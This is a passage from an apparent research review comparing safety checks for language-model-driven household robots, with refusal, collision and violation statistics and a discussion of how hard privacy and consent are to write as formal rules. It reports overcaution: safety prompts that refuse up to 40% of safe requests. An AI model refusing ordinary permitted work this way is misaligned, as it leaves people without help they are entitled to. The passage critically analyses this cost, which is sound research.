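That result has two weak points. A GPT-4 model judged safety and success by reading the lists of actions, without a robot or simulator running them. The researchers also produced the 300 warnings from tasks in the same benchmark, so although they left those tasks out of the test, the warnings suited the kinds of hazard in it. When all the warnings came from tasks about the order of steps, the system avoided violations on only 32.4% of hazardous instructions, compared with 58.6% when they came from hazardous-instruction tasks. On SafeAgentBench, a separate set of tasks, the system refused 73.3% of detailed hazardous requests, compared with 37.0% for the best of the other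 planners.

### Stopping unsafe plans and refusing safe ones

| Check | Dangerous plans or requests | Safe tasks | Source of the danger conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboGuard | share carried out fell from 92.3% to 2.3% | all ten kinds completed | a designer's rules, which a language model applies to the scene |
| Safe Planner | collisions per run fell from 4.7 to 3.0 | success fell from 67.5% to 65.8% | collisions counted in a simulator |
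| safety prompt, GPT-4 | 85% refused | up to 40% refused, 32% completed | the language model's general knowledge |
| MADRA, GPT-4 | 92% refused | 73% completed | the language models' general knowledge |
| SafeMind | share without violations rose from 41% to 71.9% | success rose from 93% to 93.8% | 300 written warnings and the language model's knowledge |

The rows can't be ranked against each other because the tests differed. RoboGuard faced disguised malicious requests, Safe Planner faced cluttered tables, and the tests of the language models contained a far higher proportion of hazardous tasks than a real home would. That proportion matters most for refusals. If 10 of every 1,000 requests were dangerous, the safety prompt at its worst would refuse 396 of the 990 safe requests to stop eight or nine dangerous ones. With GPT-4o's figures for the debate, the robot would still refuse about 150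 safe requests to stop nearly all 10 dangerous ones. Owners would probably switch off such a check within days.

RoboGuard has little effect on performance in safe tasks, possibly because its formulas are narrow. Each one forbids a particular action with a particular object and restricts nothing else, whereas a model that judges a whole instruction can only accept or refuse it.

### Harms that are hard to write as rules

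RoboGuard turned "respect privacy" into formulas like G(!inspect(person_1)), one for each person on the map. These formulas stop the robot from spying on people, but also from checking whether a person who has fallen is breathing. In a second test, where the robot helped rescue workers, Ravichandran and colleagues dropped the privacy rule and the rule about harming people, and kept only the rules against obstructing the rescuers and entering hazardous areas. The robot could then look for injured people, but only because a person had decided in advance which setting it was in.

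A more precise formula is easy to write:

G(inspect(person_1) → consent(person_1))

The rule that the robot may inspect person 1 only with that person's consent is hard to check. A camera can show where someone stands but not what they have agreed to, and their consent may depend on who is asking and what happens to the picture afterwards. The privacy breaches in *SafeMind* include looking into bathrooms, recording sensitive conversations and exposing private documents. A physics simulator would show almost no difference between a robot that tidies a letter away and one that reads it first, because the letter ends up in the same drawer.

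*Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) distinguishes physical safety from whether a decision suits its context and whether it respects people's intentions, norms and expectations. It argues that fixed checks are inadequate when those expectations are open-ended and change over time. Language models are trained on a lot of text about such norms, but in DESPITE, GPT-5 avoided social harms less often than physical dangers, so leaving these judgments to a model does not solve the problem either.

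SafeMind leaves time limits out of its store of warnings because a safe limit for cooking rice, for example, depends on the type of rice and the heat. When an instruction includes a time limit, a program or a model can check it, though the models often miscounted steps. SafeMind met 84.0% of these stated limits, compared with 98.0% of requirements about the order of actions.

### Does the simulation itself make plans safer?

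Safe Planner comes closest to answering this. Adding the predictor to the same planner reduced collisions. Li and colleagues also tested versions of the predictor that had not started from a network trained on photographs and had learned almost nothing. These gave the planner useless rankings in the same form. In the hard chair task, collisions stayed at 10.5 to 10.6 per run, the same as with no predictor, so the benefit came from what the network had learned in simulation, not from a prompt that mentioned safety.

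This isolates the effect of simulated training data on collisions, but no simulator ran the plan before the robot moved, and collisions are only one kind of harm. Gauthier and colleagues did not test PerceptTwin's judge without the simulation. Xu, Wang and colleagues counted harm and failure together, so their trial can't separate the simulation's effect on harm from its effect on task success. RoboGuard, MADRA and SafeMind don't predict future states, and their results show that a check can stop many dangerous plans or requests without simulating them.

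There is still reason to expect a rollout to help, because RoboGuard's formulas depend on the map from before the plan begins. Suppose a plan puts a bowl with a fork in it into the microwave and later switches the microwave on. The danger doesn't exist at the start, so a formula about actions has to cover every sequence that could create it. With a rollout, the program can test each predicted state for a single danger condition, metal inside a running microwave, whichever sequence led there. The validator in DESPITE works this way, but it only scored finished plans. A direct test would compare the same planner with the danger conditions given as text in its prompt and with them applied as a check on the rollout, using a separate program to count the harm.
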